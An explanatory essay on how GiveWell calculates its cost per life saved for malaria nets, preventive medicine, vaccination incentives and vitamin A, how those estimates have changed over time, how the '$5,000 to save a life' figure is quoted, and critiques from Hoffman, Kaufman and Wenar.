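# GiveWell's cost per life saved: how the figure is made, quoted and compared with spending on AI risk

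## How trials and field data produce a cost per life saved

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator, founded in 2007, that looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar and directs donations to them. Its best-known number is the cost per life saved, which is the money spent on a programme divided by the number of deaths GiveWell estimates it prevents, after a series of adjustments. According to GiveWell (2024), the average for its top charities, the small group it recommends most confidently, has typically been between $3,000 and $5,500. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to decide how to do the most good, often shorten this to "$5,000 to save a life".

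GiveWell now has four top charities. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) funds insecticide-treated bed nets, Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season, New Incentives pays families small sums to have infants vaccinated, and Helen Keller Intl provides vitamin A supplements. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes of all kinds in the year to January 2026, 29% of it to these four, and expected that year's grants to save about 86,000 lives.

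A bed net costs about $5, delivery included. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a report on a June 2024 grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, puts the net itself at about $2.38 and delivery to a household at about $3.10. Saving a life still costs thousands of dollars, because most children who receive a net would have survived without one. The philosopher Peter Singer went through the arithmetic in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), in a passage that GiveWell (2017) reprints. A charity called Nothing But Nets had told donors that a $10 net can save a life, which would mean that $100 saves ten. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated instead that every 100 nets save one child a year for the five years a net lasts, which works out at $200 per life. Singer pointed out that even this estimate was incomplete, since nobody knew how many of the delivered nets people used. GiveWell therefore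 separates the output, a net delivered, from the outcome, a death averted, and most of the work in its estimate is converting the first into the second.

### The evidence from net trials

*Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 Cochrane review by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, is the main evidence. It covers 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants. Five of those trials, with 200,833 participants, compared child deaths with treated nets and with no nets. Their pooled results showed 17% fewer deaths with nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). That is 5.6 fewer deaths (interval 3.6 to 7.6) per 1,000 children protected for a year, or roughly one death averted for every 180 child-years of protection.

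The 17% refers to deaths from every cause. Researchers in poor rural areas often have to establish why a child died by interviewing the family, which is unreliable. Two of the trials reported malaria deaths separately. In the Gambia, malaria deaths fell by 14% while all deaths fell by 23%, and in Ghana the figures were 22% and 18%. If nets work by preventing malaria, malaria deaths should fall much further than deaths in general. Either the interviews missed many malaria deaths, or malaria weakens children who then die of something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting the case for insecticide-treated nets (ITNs)*, a check of its own estimate from 2012, leans towards the second explanation.

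The main weakness of this evidence is its age, since the trials in the Cochrane review ran between 1987 and 2001. A 17% cut that saves 5.6 lives per 1,000 implies that about 33 of every 1,000 children were dying each year without nets. Child mortality has fallen considerably since then, so the same percentage cut now saves fewer lives. Mosquitoes have also become resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides on standard nets. The Cochrane reviewers did not think the evidence on resistance was strong enough to mark down the trial results, but GiveWell deducts roughly 5% to 30% for it, depending on the place and the type of net.

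### From $4,500 to one life in Guinea

GiveWell (2021) illustrated its method with a $7.2 million grant it made to AMF in 2020 for nets in Guinea, which was close to average for AMF. GiveWell has since replaced these estimates, but the steps are easier to follow than in the later versions.

At about $4.50 a net, $4,500 delivers 1,001 nets. GiveWell estimated that people use 79% of delivered nets, which leaves 795 in use. Each covers 1.8 people on average, so 1,431 people sleep under one. At Guinea's death rates, about 12 of them would die in a year without the nets, from any cause and at any age. With the nets, about 11.4 would die, which is 0.6 fewer deaths a year. The nets provide 2.1 years of coverage on average, so they avert 1.3 deaths in total (0.6 × 2.1). GiveWell then subtracted a little over a fifth for the donation's effect on other funders, leaving 1.0 deaths averted.

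A fall from 12 deaths to 11.4 is only 5%, compared with 17% in the trials, because GiveWell applied the 17% to children between one month and five years old, while the 12 deaths also include newborns, older children and adults. If about 3.5 of the 12 are children in that age range, a 17% reduction would prevent about 0.6 deaths. The match is approximate, since GiveWell also adjusted for how many children would die if net distributions stopped. Much of the cost of saving a life arises because AMF has to buy nets for whole households, and most of the people who sleep under them would be at little risk of dying from malaria even without them.

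GiveWell's later report, *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), instead starts with deaths due to malaria and uses another result from the Cochrane review, a 45% fall in malaria cases across five trials. The calculation for Uganda is as follows.

- A net costs $4.25. Since people use only 63% of nets, with 1.8 people under each and 17% of those people under five, the cost per young child covered is about $22. A grant of $1 million therefore covers about 45,000 young children, for roughly two years each.
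- Without nets, 0.64% of these children would die each year from malaria or its indirect effects.
- Sleeping under a net cuts that risk by 51%. This is higher than 45% because only about 70% of people in the trials used their nets, so the protection for someone who did use one was greater than the average. Resistance then pulls the estimate back down.

Multiplying these together gives a little under 300 deaths averted, at about $3,400 each. After further adjustments, mainly a 32% cut for the effect on other funders, GiveWell's final figure for Uganda is about $5,000.

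GiveWell worked a similar example in 2024 for Malaria Consortium in Nigeria, where $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses of preventive medicine, enough to protect 498 children through the malaria season. GiveWell expects 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and the older ones around them, including 2.9 during the season. The medicine prevents 46% of the deaths during the season, or 1.3 deaths, and the adjustment for other funders reduces this to 1.0.

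### What other funders would have done

GiveWell calls this last adjustment "funging", from "fungible". If AMF pays for a net campaign, a government or the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, may spend elsewhere what it would have spent on those nets. GiveWell's 2023 report on nets estimated a 20% to 60% chance, depending on the country, that other funders would have paid for the nets, and marked the programme down by about 15% to 40%. The range is wider for preventive malaria medicine, with deductions from 7% to 51% in GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024).

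Another kind of funging happens inside GiveWell. Suppose a donor gives $50 directly to Helen Keller Intl for a need that GiveWell was going to fund anyway. GiveWell then spends the $50 it saved on the next best option, which might be nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets. GiveWell leaves this effect out of its published averages, which describe grants from money it controls, not individual donations.

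### The published averages

The most recent averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024. They come from GiveWell's explanation of its impact estimates (GiveWell, 2021), which it last updated in November 2025.

| Charity | Output | Cost per output | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | Net delivered to a household | $6 | $5,500 |
| New Incentives | Infant vaccinated who would otherwise have gone without | $146 | $4,500 |
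| Malaria Consortium | Child treated with a full course of medicine | $7 | $4,000 |
| Helen Keller Intl | Child receiving vitamin A supplements | $2 | $3,500 |

GiveWell rounds the cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models are precise enough to distinguish differences of a few hundred dollars. Dividing the cost per life saved by the cost per net, or per extra infant vaccinated, implies that saving one life takes around 900 nets or about 30 extra vaccinated infants. All the figures are forecasts, which GiveWell settles shortly before it makes each grant and does not revise when the model changes.

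Costs also vary widely around these averages. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium for the same kind of work. In Borno, a state in Nigeria, treating a child cost $6 and saving a life about $3,500. In Togo the costs were $12 and $6,500. Delivery costs explain only part of such gaps. GiveWell rated the programme in Burkina Faso about twice as cost-effective as the one in Chad, largely because more people die of malaria in Burkina Faso.

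A donor deciding whether to give now needs the marginal cost, which is the cost per life saved by the next donation and can be well above the average. GiveWell explains the difference with a hypothetical example. AMF could spend $1 million in the worst-affected parts of Nigeria and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It could spend another $2 million where malaria is less common and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been donated pays $8,000. GiveWell publishes averages of past grants because a marginal figure would change with every donation, and it warns that future grants will probably be less cost-effective than past ones.

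### Moral weights and the funding bar

The cost per life saved counts only deaths. Preventing malaria also spares children illness and may raise their earnings as adults. GiveWell leaves these benefits out of the headline figure but includes them when it decides what to fund. To compare them with averted deaths, it uses a common unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five from malaria is worth 116 units, and averting the death of someone older is worth 73. GiveWell calls these numbers moral weights. They are value judgments, informed in part by a survey of people similar to those its programmes reach, and a donor could reasonably choose others.

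GiveWell then compares each programme with a benchmark of giving cash to people living on $2.15 a day, which does about 0.003 units of good per dollar. In Uganda, for example, averting a child's death costs $3,400, so a dollar buys about 0.034 units, which GiveWell scores at 10 times the benchmark. Averting child deaths accounts for 59% of the main benefits. Preventing deaths of older people contributes 9% and higher later income 32%, and adding these raises the score to about 17. GiveWell adds 38% for smaller benefits, such as savings on medical treatment, which brings the score to about 24. It then subtracts 4% for factors specific to AMF and 32% for funging, which leaves a final score of 15.5.

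A programme normally has to reach a minimum score, called the funding bar, to receive a grant. In May 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6. GiveWell can lower the bar when it expects more money, because it can then fund good opportunities that it would previously have had to turn down (GiveWell, 2026). In the 2023 net estimates, places where saving a life cost $8,000 scored about 9, and places where it cost $3,000 scored about 23. By the same proportions, a net programme that only just cleared a bar of 6 would cost roughly $12,000 per life saved. Most of the programmes GiveWell funds score well above the bar, so $12,000 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical cost.

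Growing funding puts upward pressure on GiveWell's cost per life saved. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, and its partner Good Ventures would add $3.5 billion to the $1 billion they had already committed for 2026. Reid accepts that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, and gives this as a reason to spend early, while saving a life still costs less. The averages for 2022 to 2024 predate this expansion.

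### Measured and judged inputs

The inputs to these estimates vary widely in quality. Trials measured the effect of nets on illness and death. AMF and its partners keep accounts of what they spend, though GiveWell lacks permission to publish some of the prices and has not examined in detail how AMF counts the nets it distributes. Surveyors estimate how many people share a net by visiting homes, counting the nets hanging there and asking who slept under them. In Uganda the average was 1.88 people per net. GiveWell lowered that by 6% because people tend to over-report doing what they think they should, but it has no data on how large the correction should be. To estimate how long nets last, it relied on 11 monitoring studies of a single brand and assumed that newer types last equally long.

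Other inputs are mostly judgment. GiveWell assumes that people today use nets 10% less than people in the trials did, after looking at several sources that roughly support this. It discounts the evidence on later income by 70% because that evidence comes from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria. The number of malaria deaths is also partly a guess, because the countries concerned don't keep reliable records of causes of death. GiveWell uses modelled rates from the Global Burden of Disease project and adds 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one.

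GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness numbers as "extremely rough". To show where the uncertainty lies, its staff gave each main input a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the true value. With everything else held fixed, the range for the effect of nets on malaria deaths moves Uganda's score only between 14 and 17. The range for other funders' behaviour moves it between 10 and 20, and the range for the malaria death rate between 8 and 21. These ranges are subjective, but the ordering is plausible. The randomised trials settled fairly well whether nets work, and better death records would probably change the cost per life more than a new trial would. If malaria kills half as many children in an area as GiveWell thinks, saving one of them with nets costs about twice as much.

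## What the record of past estimates shows

GiveWell's lowest published cost per life saved in 2009 was about a tenth of what it now quotes for AMF. Its top-ranked charity that year was VillageReach, which works to raise vaccination rates. VillageReach put the cost of its pilot project at under $200 per life saved, while GiveWell put it at $545, an estimate it called conservative. In 2011 GiveWell re-examined the pilot, decided that the case for AMF was less uncertain, and ranked AMF first.

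| Date | Charity | Cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | VillageReach | $545 | GiveWell's "conservative" estimate |
| End of 2011 | AMF | $1,600 | Next donation, children under five only |
| End of 2012 | AMF | $2,300 | As in 2011, with lower child mortality |
| Mid-2015 | AMF | $3,340 | Average cost, with a deduction for insecticide resistance |
| 2020 | AMF | $4,500 | One grant, for Guinea, close to AMF's average |
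| 2021 | AMF | $5,500 | Average for the year |
| 2022–2024 | AMF | $5,500 | Average for three years |

The 2015 figure comes from *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, a draft essay that retraced the calculation in the spreadsheet GiveWell used at the time. The entries vary in what they measure. In 2011 and 2012 GiveWell counted only deaths of children under five, while the Guinea estimate covers deaths at any age and allows for the effect on other funders.

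### AMF's own estimate

GiveWell's *Update on Against Malaria Foundation’s costs* (2012) put the cost per life saved at $1,600 for the next donation, or $1,700 counting AMF's own running costs. AMF thought GiveWell's figure was far too high. It told donors on its website that $100, the price of 20 nets at $5 each, saves a life. Rob Mather, AMF's founder, defended a low figure in a comment on GiveWell's post. He started from the Cochrane finding that nets save one young child for roughly every 160 years of use. For 20 nets to save a life, each has to protect young children for eight years in total, for instance two under-fives sharing it for four years. Mather accepted that this was probably too optimistic, since AMF was by then covering whole communities. New data, still incomplete, suggested 20 to 100 nets per life, or $100 to $500.

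Mather also disputed GiveWell's inputs. GiveWell assumed that a net lasts 2.2 years, while Mather expected more than three. It left out people over five, who accounted for about 30% of malaria deaths by Mather's figures, and it counted the cost of delivery as well as the net. Changing the last two inputs gave Mather an estimate of about $1,055 per life saved. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that even if nets lasted twice as long as GiveWell assumed, the estimate would only fall to about $530, still outside AMF's range.

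Later evidence has mostly favoured GiveWell. It used 2.1 years of coverage for Guinea, and GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) put the life of a net in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at only 18 to 24 months. GiveWell has moved towards Mather's position on older people and now counts their deaths, though they add little to its estimates.

### The deworming error

In its early years GiveWell took most of its cost-effectiveness figures from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work published in 2006. In 2011 it examined the book's estimate for deworming (treating people for parasitic worms) in depth and found errors that made the published figure wrong by a factor of about 100. If a programme appears to provide a year of healthy life for $10 but the true cost is $1,000, a donor who trusts the published figure will wrongly rank it above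 almost everything else.

GiveWell stopped relying on other people's estimates and now does its own analysis of every grant it considers. It publishes the details of the grants it recommends, so readers can check the calculations. The most important check came the following year, from inside GiveWell.

### The 2012 review of nets

GiveWell asked Jonah Sinick, one of its research analysts, to list as many problems as possible with its pages on AMF and nets. Sinick noticed that the central number looked too high to be possible. Following the Cochrane review, GiveWell assumed that protecting 1,000 children under five for a year saves about 5.5 lives. If those were all malaria deaths, malaria would have to kill at least 5.5 of every 1,000 young children a year. Among the countries AMF was considering, it killed that many in 2010 only in Mali. In most of the others the rate was between 2 and 3,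 so preventing every malaria death would have saved at most 3 lives per 1,000.

Sinick checked whether malaria deaths were low because people already had nets. In 1990, before the trials, rates were already below 5.5 per 1,000 children in about half the countries. GiveWell then made a rough calculation that if nets prevent about 20% of malaria deaths, a country with 3 malaria deaths per 1,000 children would see 0.6 averted, about a ninth of what GiveWell had assumed. Even with the highest death rates it could find, from 2000, its estimate looked three to five times too favourable in most countries. It feared the true error was a factor of five to ten, which would have put the cost per life at $8,000 to $16,000.

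The comparison was flawed because the 5.5 lives were deaths from any cause, while the national figures covered only deaths classed as malaria. If malaria also kills indirectly, nets can prevent more deaths than are recorded as malaria deaths. GiveWell had suspected that researchers ran the trials in places with unusually severe malaria, but the data did not support this. Of the two trials that reported malaria deaths separately, one had a rate about twice the national average and the other had a rate below it.

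GiveWell found some support for this assumption in the trials, where nets also reduced anaemia and spleen enlargement. The numbers were consistent with it too, since a 20% cut in child deaths from all causes, at 1995 death rates, comes to about 5.7 lives per 1,000 in the trial countries and 6 in AMF's countries. GiveWell's later allowance for indirect deaths rests on the same assumption.

The check did find a smaller problem. By 2011 child mortality in these countries was roughly 30% lower than during the trials, so the same percentage cut would save about 4 lives per 1,000. That raised the cost per life from about $1,600 to $2,300. GiveWell considered raising it only to $2,000, because nets might have caused part of the decline, and deaths could rise again without them. It also acknowledged that better general health might already be saving the same children that nets would have saved, in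 which case more nets would save nobody.

### Why the figure kept rising

Nearly all of the increase comes from lower estimates of how many deaths each net prevents, and very little from the price of nets. In 2012 GiveWell put the full cost of a delivered net at $5.54, including $0.15 for staff and office costs that it had previously missed. The recent average is about $6. At $1,700 per life, it took about 300 nets to save a life in 2012, compared with about 900 now.

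Those estimates change often. GiveWell (2022) listed 43 changes to its models between March and August of that year, including five corrected errors. One error overstated how much preventive malaria medicine raises children's later earnings, because a formula counted the medicine as reducing malaria all year instead of only during the high season. Correcting it changed the programme's overall score but not its cost per life saved.

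Other changes were matters of judgment. In Nigerian states that the Global Fund supports, GiveWell raised from 20% to 35% its estimate of the chance that the Global Fund would have paid for the nets anyway. If the Global Fund money this freed did no good elsewhere, that revision alone would raise the cost per life by nearly a quarter. In Chad, the only recent insecticide tests came from around two cities, where standard insecticide killed 1% to 5% of mosquitoes. GiveWell doubted that it worked that poorly across the whole country, so it mixed in older, more varied results.

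The average cost per life also depends on the mix of grants. In a July 2023 update of its impact estimates, GiveWell (2021) described two grants for preventive malaria medicine from March 2020: $2.8 million for Chad, at $8,000 per life, and $3.4 million for Burkina Faso, at $2,000. Together they average about $3,000 per life. If GiveWell had spent $5 million of the same money in Chad and the rest in Burkina Faso, the average would have been about $5,000, with no change in either country's cost per life.

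GiveWell also expects costs to rise as it uses up the cheapest opportunities. It has not recalculated its older grants, so it is hard to tell how much this has contributed so far. When GiveWell adds up the lives its donors have saved, it assumes that money given between 2009 and 2019 was as cost-effective as money given in 2021. It therefore credits someone who gave to AMF in 2012 with one life for every $5,500, though it told donors at the time that the figure was about $2,000. GiveWell considers this assumption conservative, since it thinks its top charities have probably become less cost-effective.

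The recent figures do not continue the trend, however. Malaria Consortium's average cost per life saved fell from $5,000 for grants made in 2022 to $4,000 for grants made from 2022 to 2024. New Incentives' average fell from $5,000 to $4,500 and Helen Keller Intl's from $4,000 to $3,500, while AMF's stayed at $5,500. Because the 2022 grants count towards both averages, the later grants to the three charities whose averages fell must have cost even less per life than the 2022 to 2024 averages. Helen Keller Intl's cost per life fell even though the rounded cost of supplements for a child rose from $1 to $2.

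### The optimizer's curse

The charity with the lowest estimated cost per life saved tends to cost more than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased on its own. Suppose three charities each save a life for $5,000, and each estimate is equally likely to come out at $4,000 or $6,000. A donor who picks the lowest will see an estimate of $4,000 seven times out of eight, but will still pay $5,000 per life. With ten charities, this would happen more than 99.9% of the time. The effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it is worst when the estimates are noisy and the charities are close in quality.

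A common reply is that the donor hasn't lost anything, because choosing between charities only requires knowing how they rank. If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting for the curse makes the top charities look less impressive but doesn't change their order.

That stops being true when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a typical health programme saves 100 lives per $1 million. Good trials suggest that charity A saves 200, and thin evidence suggests that charity B saves 250. An analyst might give 80% weight to the evidence for A and 40% to the evidence for B, with the remaining weight on the typical figure. The estimates then become 180 lives for A and 160 for B, so the ranking reverses. Karnofsky has argued for discounts of this kind, and GiveWell warned in 2012 that its cost per life saved did not include one and "should not be taken literally". The size of the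 estimate also matters to a donor comparing nets with a cause that GiveWell hasn't evaluated.

### What later checks found

If the curse were still inflating GiveWell's estimates, reviews of finished grants should tend to find less impact than it had forecast. GiveWell has begun such reviews, usually two to three years after making a grant. In its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, described a review that found about twice the expected impact per dollar, partly because donors' dollars bought more cash transfers and staff time. Alex Cohen, also of GiveWell, concluded that the estimates it makes before a grant are "pretty noisy". The higher impact in this case doesn't show that GiveWell is generally too cautious, because a gain in what the dollar buys is partly luck.

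GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* discusses another review, of AMF's past net campaigns in DRC, which used evidence from outside GiveWell's own model. A national survey showed that malaria infections had fallen by about as much as GiveWell had predicted. A local firm also interviewed households and community leaders, who confirmed the records of nets received. This evidence makes it more likely that nets work roughly as well in ordinary campaigns as they did in trials. The survey measured infections, so the number of deaths averted is still an inference.

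GiveWell has also tried red teaming, or deliberately looking for faults in its own research. In October 2024 it published lessons from red teaming its top charities, and in December 2025 it published lessons from using AI to red team.

### More money and a lower bar

The DRC review led to GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million to AMF in May 2026 for 92 million nets. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death averted, well below AMF's recent average. The Global Fund is paying for much of the distribution, so the total cost across all funders is higher. But nets can also prevent many deaths in DRC, where GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of children die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to around 56% of those deaths.

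So a very large grant can still save lives at a low cost each if it goes somewhere with enough malaria. It is less clear how long such opportunities will last at GiveWell's planned rate of spending. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and aims to provide at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032. Coefficient Giving's commitment of 30 November 2026 includes $2 billion for malaria. Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can fund, even as marginal cost-effectiveness falls. Some of the malaria money will go through a new partnership with the Global Fund, which will concentrate on countries with a high malaria burden and support only programmes that meet GiveWell's bar. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) puts AMF's own capacity at $4 billion to $5 billion over six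 years, though AMF has an obvious interest in a high number.

The effect on the funding bar has been modest so far. In 2025, when the bar was generally 8 times the benchmark, GiveWell estimated that its spending averaged 16 times the benchmark. GiveWell (2026) expected that lowering the bar to 6 times would allow about $90 million of extra grants this year, a small part of the total. In September, before the latest commitment, it still gave the bar as 6 times.

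Coefficient Giving has gone further, halving the bar for its own global health grants to the equivalent of about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It wants the two bars to converge and thinks GiveWell may lower its own again. By the same rough scaling that gave $12,000 per life at a bar of 6, a net programme that scored 4.5 would cost about $16,000 per life. Coefficient Giving also warns that much of the future money it expects depends on the value of very volatile assets and may never arrive. If it doesn't, GiveWell may have to raise its bar again.

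## How the figure is quoted, and what critics say

Peter Singer's most famous argument starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so anyone who can save a child overseas at a similar sacrifice should do so too. How much this requires people to give depends on the cost of saving a child. In a 1997 essay, quoted by Benjamin Hoffman in *A drowning child is hard to find* (2019), Singer suggested that the price of a shirt, a CD or an evening out would be enough. GiveWell's estimate is perhaps a hundred times higher.

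The figure also lets people estimate how many lives they could save on a given salary. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it could save one life a year, or about 40 over a career. Hoffman, who used to work at GiveWell, reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism told people on typical American incomes that they could save dozens of lives by giving to AMF. The arithmetic works only if saving a life still costs $5,000 in 40 years, which GiveWell doesn't expect.

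People quote the figure with varying care. At a GiveWell donor briefing in December 2021, Elie Hassenfeld said that "very roughly speaking" its recommendations avert a death for about $5,000. Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* (2024), wrote that four charities can save a child's life for about $5,000, and included the word "estimate" and the separate averages only in an endnote. In May 2025 Bill Gates told the *New York Times* that "normally we're saving lives for $2,000 or $3,000", and for less since new problems had arisen. A newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum asked about Gates's claim in *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* (2025). The newcomer couldn't tell which programmes Gates meant, but was more careful than Gates and gave GiveWell's figure as a current estimate of $3,500 to $5,500.

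Roser compares the $5,000 with the roughly $1 million that Britain will spend to save a life, and concludes that the same $1 million could save 200 children through the best charities. The British figure is a guideline maximum of £30,000 for a year of healthy life, multiplied by 27 years, whereas the $5,000 is an average. GiveWell's cut-off is now nearer $12,000 per life, by the rough scaling used earlier. Comparing the British maximum with that cut-off reduces the ratio from 200 to about 80, which is still very large.

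### What donors believe

Few donors know any of these numbers. Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues, whose 2020 survey Roser cites, asked 168 Americans how much money an average charity helping the world's poorest people would need to save as many lives as the most cost-effective one saves with $1,000. The median answer was $1,500, a ratio of 1.5. The median ratio was 2 among 200 Oxford students and 50 among 861 effective altruists. A group of 45 experts in global health, development and charity evaluation, who answered a similar question, put it at 100.

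The Americans also greatly underestimated the cost itself. The median respondent thought that the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. If the best charities need $5,000 and the experts' ratio is right, an average charity needs $500,000. So the slogan implies that saving a life costs much more than most people thought, and that choosing the right charity matters much more too.

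The experts' ratio is also a judgment. The researchers found some of the experts by asking others for names, and warned all the experts that the question might be underspecified. A quarter of the experts gave a ratio of 14 or less, but three-quarters of the Americans in the first survey said 4 or less, so the groups still disagree strongly.

Correcting the mistake changes some people's choices. In another experiment, the researchers asked 423 Americans to donate a hypothetical $100, either entirely to the better of two charities or split 60–40. Of those told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything, compared with 56% of those told that it was 100 times as effective. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) found that donors also had mistaken beliefs about disaster relief, overheads and splitting donations, and that some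 lacked the motivation to give effectively.

### Common misreadings

The cost of saving a life varies, even within one programme. Roser notes that GiveWell's February 2024 estimates for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme ranged from about $1,000 to $8,500 per death averted, depending on the country. Even if a $5,000 donation averts one death on average, it will avert none about 37% of the time, assuming the deaths averted are independent of each other. A donor can reasonably say that $5,000 saves one life in expectation, but not that a particular donation saved a particular child.

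A past average also doesn't show what the next donation will do. GiveWell warned readers of its Guinea example that the $4,500 did not reflect the programme's future cost. In 2021 Hassenfeld expected the threshold for GiveWell's grants to rise from $5,000 per life to $6,000 and then $8,000. He welcomed this because it would mean that the cheapest ways to save a life had run out. GiveWell's average costs haven't risen this way, but its threshold has already passed $8,000.

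Some people also read the $5,000 as the cost of a "life saved equivalent", which includes other benefits, such as higher earnings, converted into lives. The blogger Ozy Brennan explained it this way in *How Much Money Saves A Life?*, then added a correction after a reader, Erin, pointed to GiveWell's 2021 spreadsheet. It put AMF's cost in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at $3,713 per life, counting only deaths averted. The confusion is understandable because people have used both measures. For example, SoGive's *How cost-effective is cost-effective?* (2020) used GiveWell's 2019 model and concluded that about $2,000 buys an outcome "about as good as saving a life".

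Mixing up the two measures gives an error of more than a factor of two. In the Uganda example, averting children's deaths at $3,400 each scored 10, and the programme's final score was 15.5. Scaling the cost by these scores gives about $2,200 for a benefit equal to saving one child, compared with GiveWell's $5,000 for an actual life.

Karnofsky wrote in 2007 that a child in sub-Saharan Africa who survived to age five had roughly an even chance of reaching 60. Saving two such children would therefore give, on average, one full life that would otherwise have been lost. A reader quoted that passage in reply to a_mai's *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life* (2020). The figure may also count the same child twice, if nets or medicine save that child in one year and again in the next. GiveWell's *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year?* estimated that this overstates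 the total impact by about 10%, with a worst case of 80%.

A subtler mistake is to divide two of GiveWell's annual totals that cover different grants. GiveWell notes that the 86,000 lives come only from grants with reduced mortality as a primary outcome, while the $427 million for 2025 covers all grants. Dividing the money by the lives gives about $4,965 per life, which seems to confirm the slogan. But according to GiveWell's breakdown, about 17% of the money went to livelihoods, family planning, iron supplements and general research. If none of those grants aimed mainly at preventing deaths and all the others did, the cost would be about $4,100 per life. The true share may be different, but removing any money that wasn't meant to prevent deaths lowers the result.

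The division makes more sense when both totals cover the same programmes. From 2009 to 2021 GiveWell directed $748 million to its life-saving top charities and estimated that this would save about 159,000 lives, or one for every $4,700. Even this only weakly confirms the usual figure, because GiveWell estimated much of that total by applying its 2021 costs to older donations.

### Hoffman on the funding gap

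Hoffman thinks the figure is implausibly low. About 10 million people a year die from infectious diseases, malnutrition, and conditions related to pregnancy and birth. At $5,000 each, preventing all these deaths would cost $50 billion a year. Halving the roughly 620,000 annual deaths from malaria would cost $1.55 billion a year at the same price. Hoffman argued that the Gates Foundation could pay that much almost indefinitely, and Good Ventures could for a couple of years.

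Neither had done so, and Hoffman concluded that either the foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died, or lives couldn't really be saved at that price. GiveWell had even advised Good Ventures not to fully fund GiveWell's top charities, out of concern that Good Ventures would pay for more than its "fair share" of lives. Hoffman thought donors should treat the figure as marketing. If a foundation believed the figure, he thought, it should run a decisive test, such as trying to eliminate malaria deaths in one country for a year.

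Jeff Kaufman replied in *There's Lots More To Do* (2019) that there are plenty of other ways to help. Giving $1,000 to each of the world's billion poorest people, for example, would cost $1 trillion, far more than any foundation has. Kaufman also thought donors shouldn't stop giving when the cost of saving a life rises above $5,000. Kaufman argued that well-off effective altruists should be willing to pay closer to $100,000, and the US government values a life at about $9 million. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing left to fund, but it doesn't defend the $5,000 estimate.

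In the comments on Hoffman's post, Alexander Gordon-Brown objected that the $50 billion figure assumes every death is equally cheap to prevent. The easiest deaths to prevent are cheap, but the rest cost more, perhaps far more. He also objected to comparing an annual cost with a foundation's total wealth. The Gates Foundation was giving away a few billion dollars a year, and if it spent everything in two or three years, it would have nothing left for later opportunities.

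Hoffman accepted that far fewer than 10 million deaths a year can be prevented at the advertised price, but thought this supported the argument. If there are few such opportunities, existing funders can afford them all, and a small donor who pays for one mostly saves those funders money.

Gordon-Brown is right about the figure, because GiveWell's estimate for a particular grant can be accurate even if preventing the ten-millionth death would be very expensive. Hoffman still has a point about what an individual donor achieves, since GiveWell's published averages leave out the GiveWell money that a private donation can free up.

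Large funders have since acted more as if they believe the figure. Coefficient Giving committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2023 through 2025, according to GiveWell. The commitments Reid announced for 2026 through 2028 total $4.5 billion. GiveWell is also funding 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which comes fairly close to the large purchase Hoffman wanted to see. However, the review of earlier campaigns there measured infections, not deaths, so it wasn't the decisive test Hoffman had in mind.

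### Wenar on harms and credit

In the *Wired* article *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar argues that GiveWell advertises the benefits of aid and leaves out the harms. People use bed nets for fishing, which may deplete the fish that others depend on. GiveWell's own analysis of New Incentives describes armed attacks on places that hold the charity's money, including one in which a bandit looking for the money killed two people and kidnapped two children. Charities can also hire health workers away from government clinics, or weaken the pressure on a government to look after its citizens. Wenar thinks GiveWell should publish the number of deaths it believes it has caused alongside the number of lives it has saved.

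In a comment on *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a forum discussion of the article, GiveWell said that its research "incorporates potential downsides or unintended consequences" and that parts of the article were misleading or inaccurate. Brennan's account of the model partly supports this. GiveWell allows for children who fall ill from malaria medicine and for the risk that malaria parasites become resistant to it. It also deducts nets that people don't sleep under, so it already counts a net used for fishing as protecting nobody.

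Wenar says the calculation leaves out the harm to people who depend on the fish. Brennan says there is no evidence that fishing with treated nets harms fish stocks, while Wenar cites several more recent studies of possible harms. Neither estimates how many people might die as a result.

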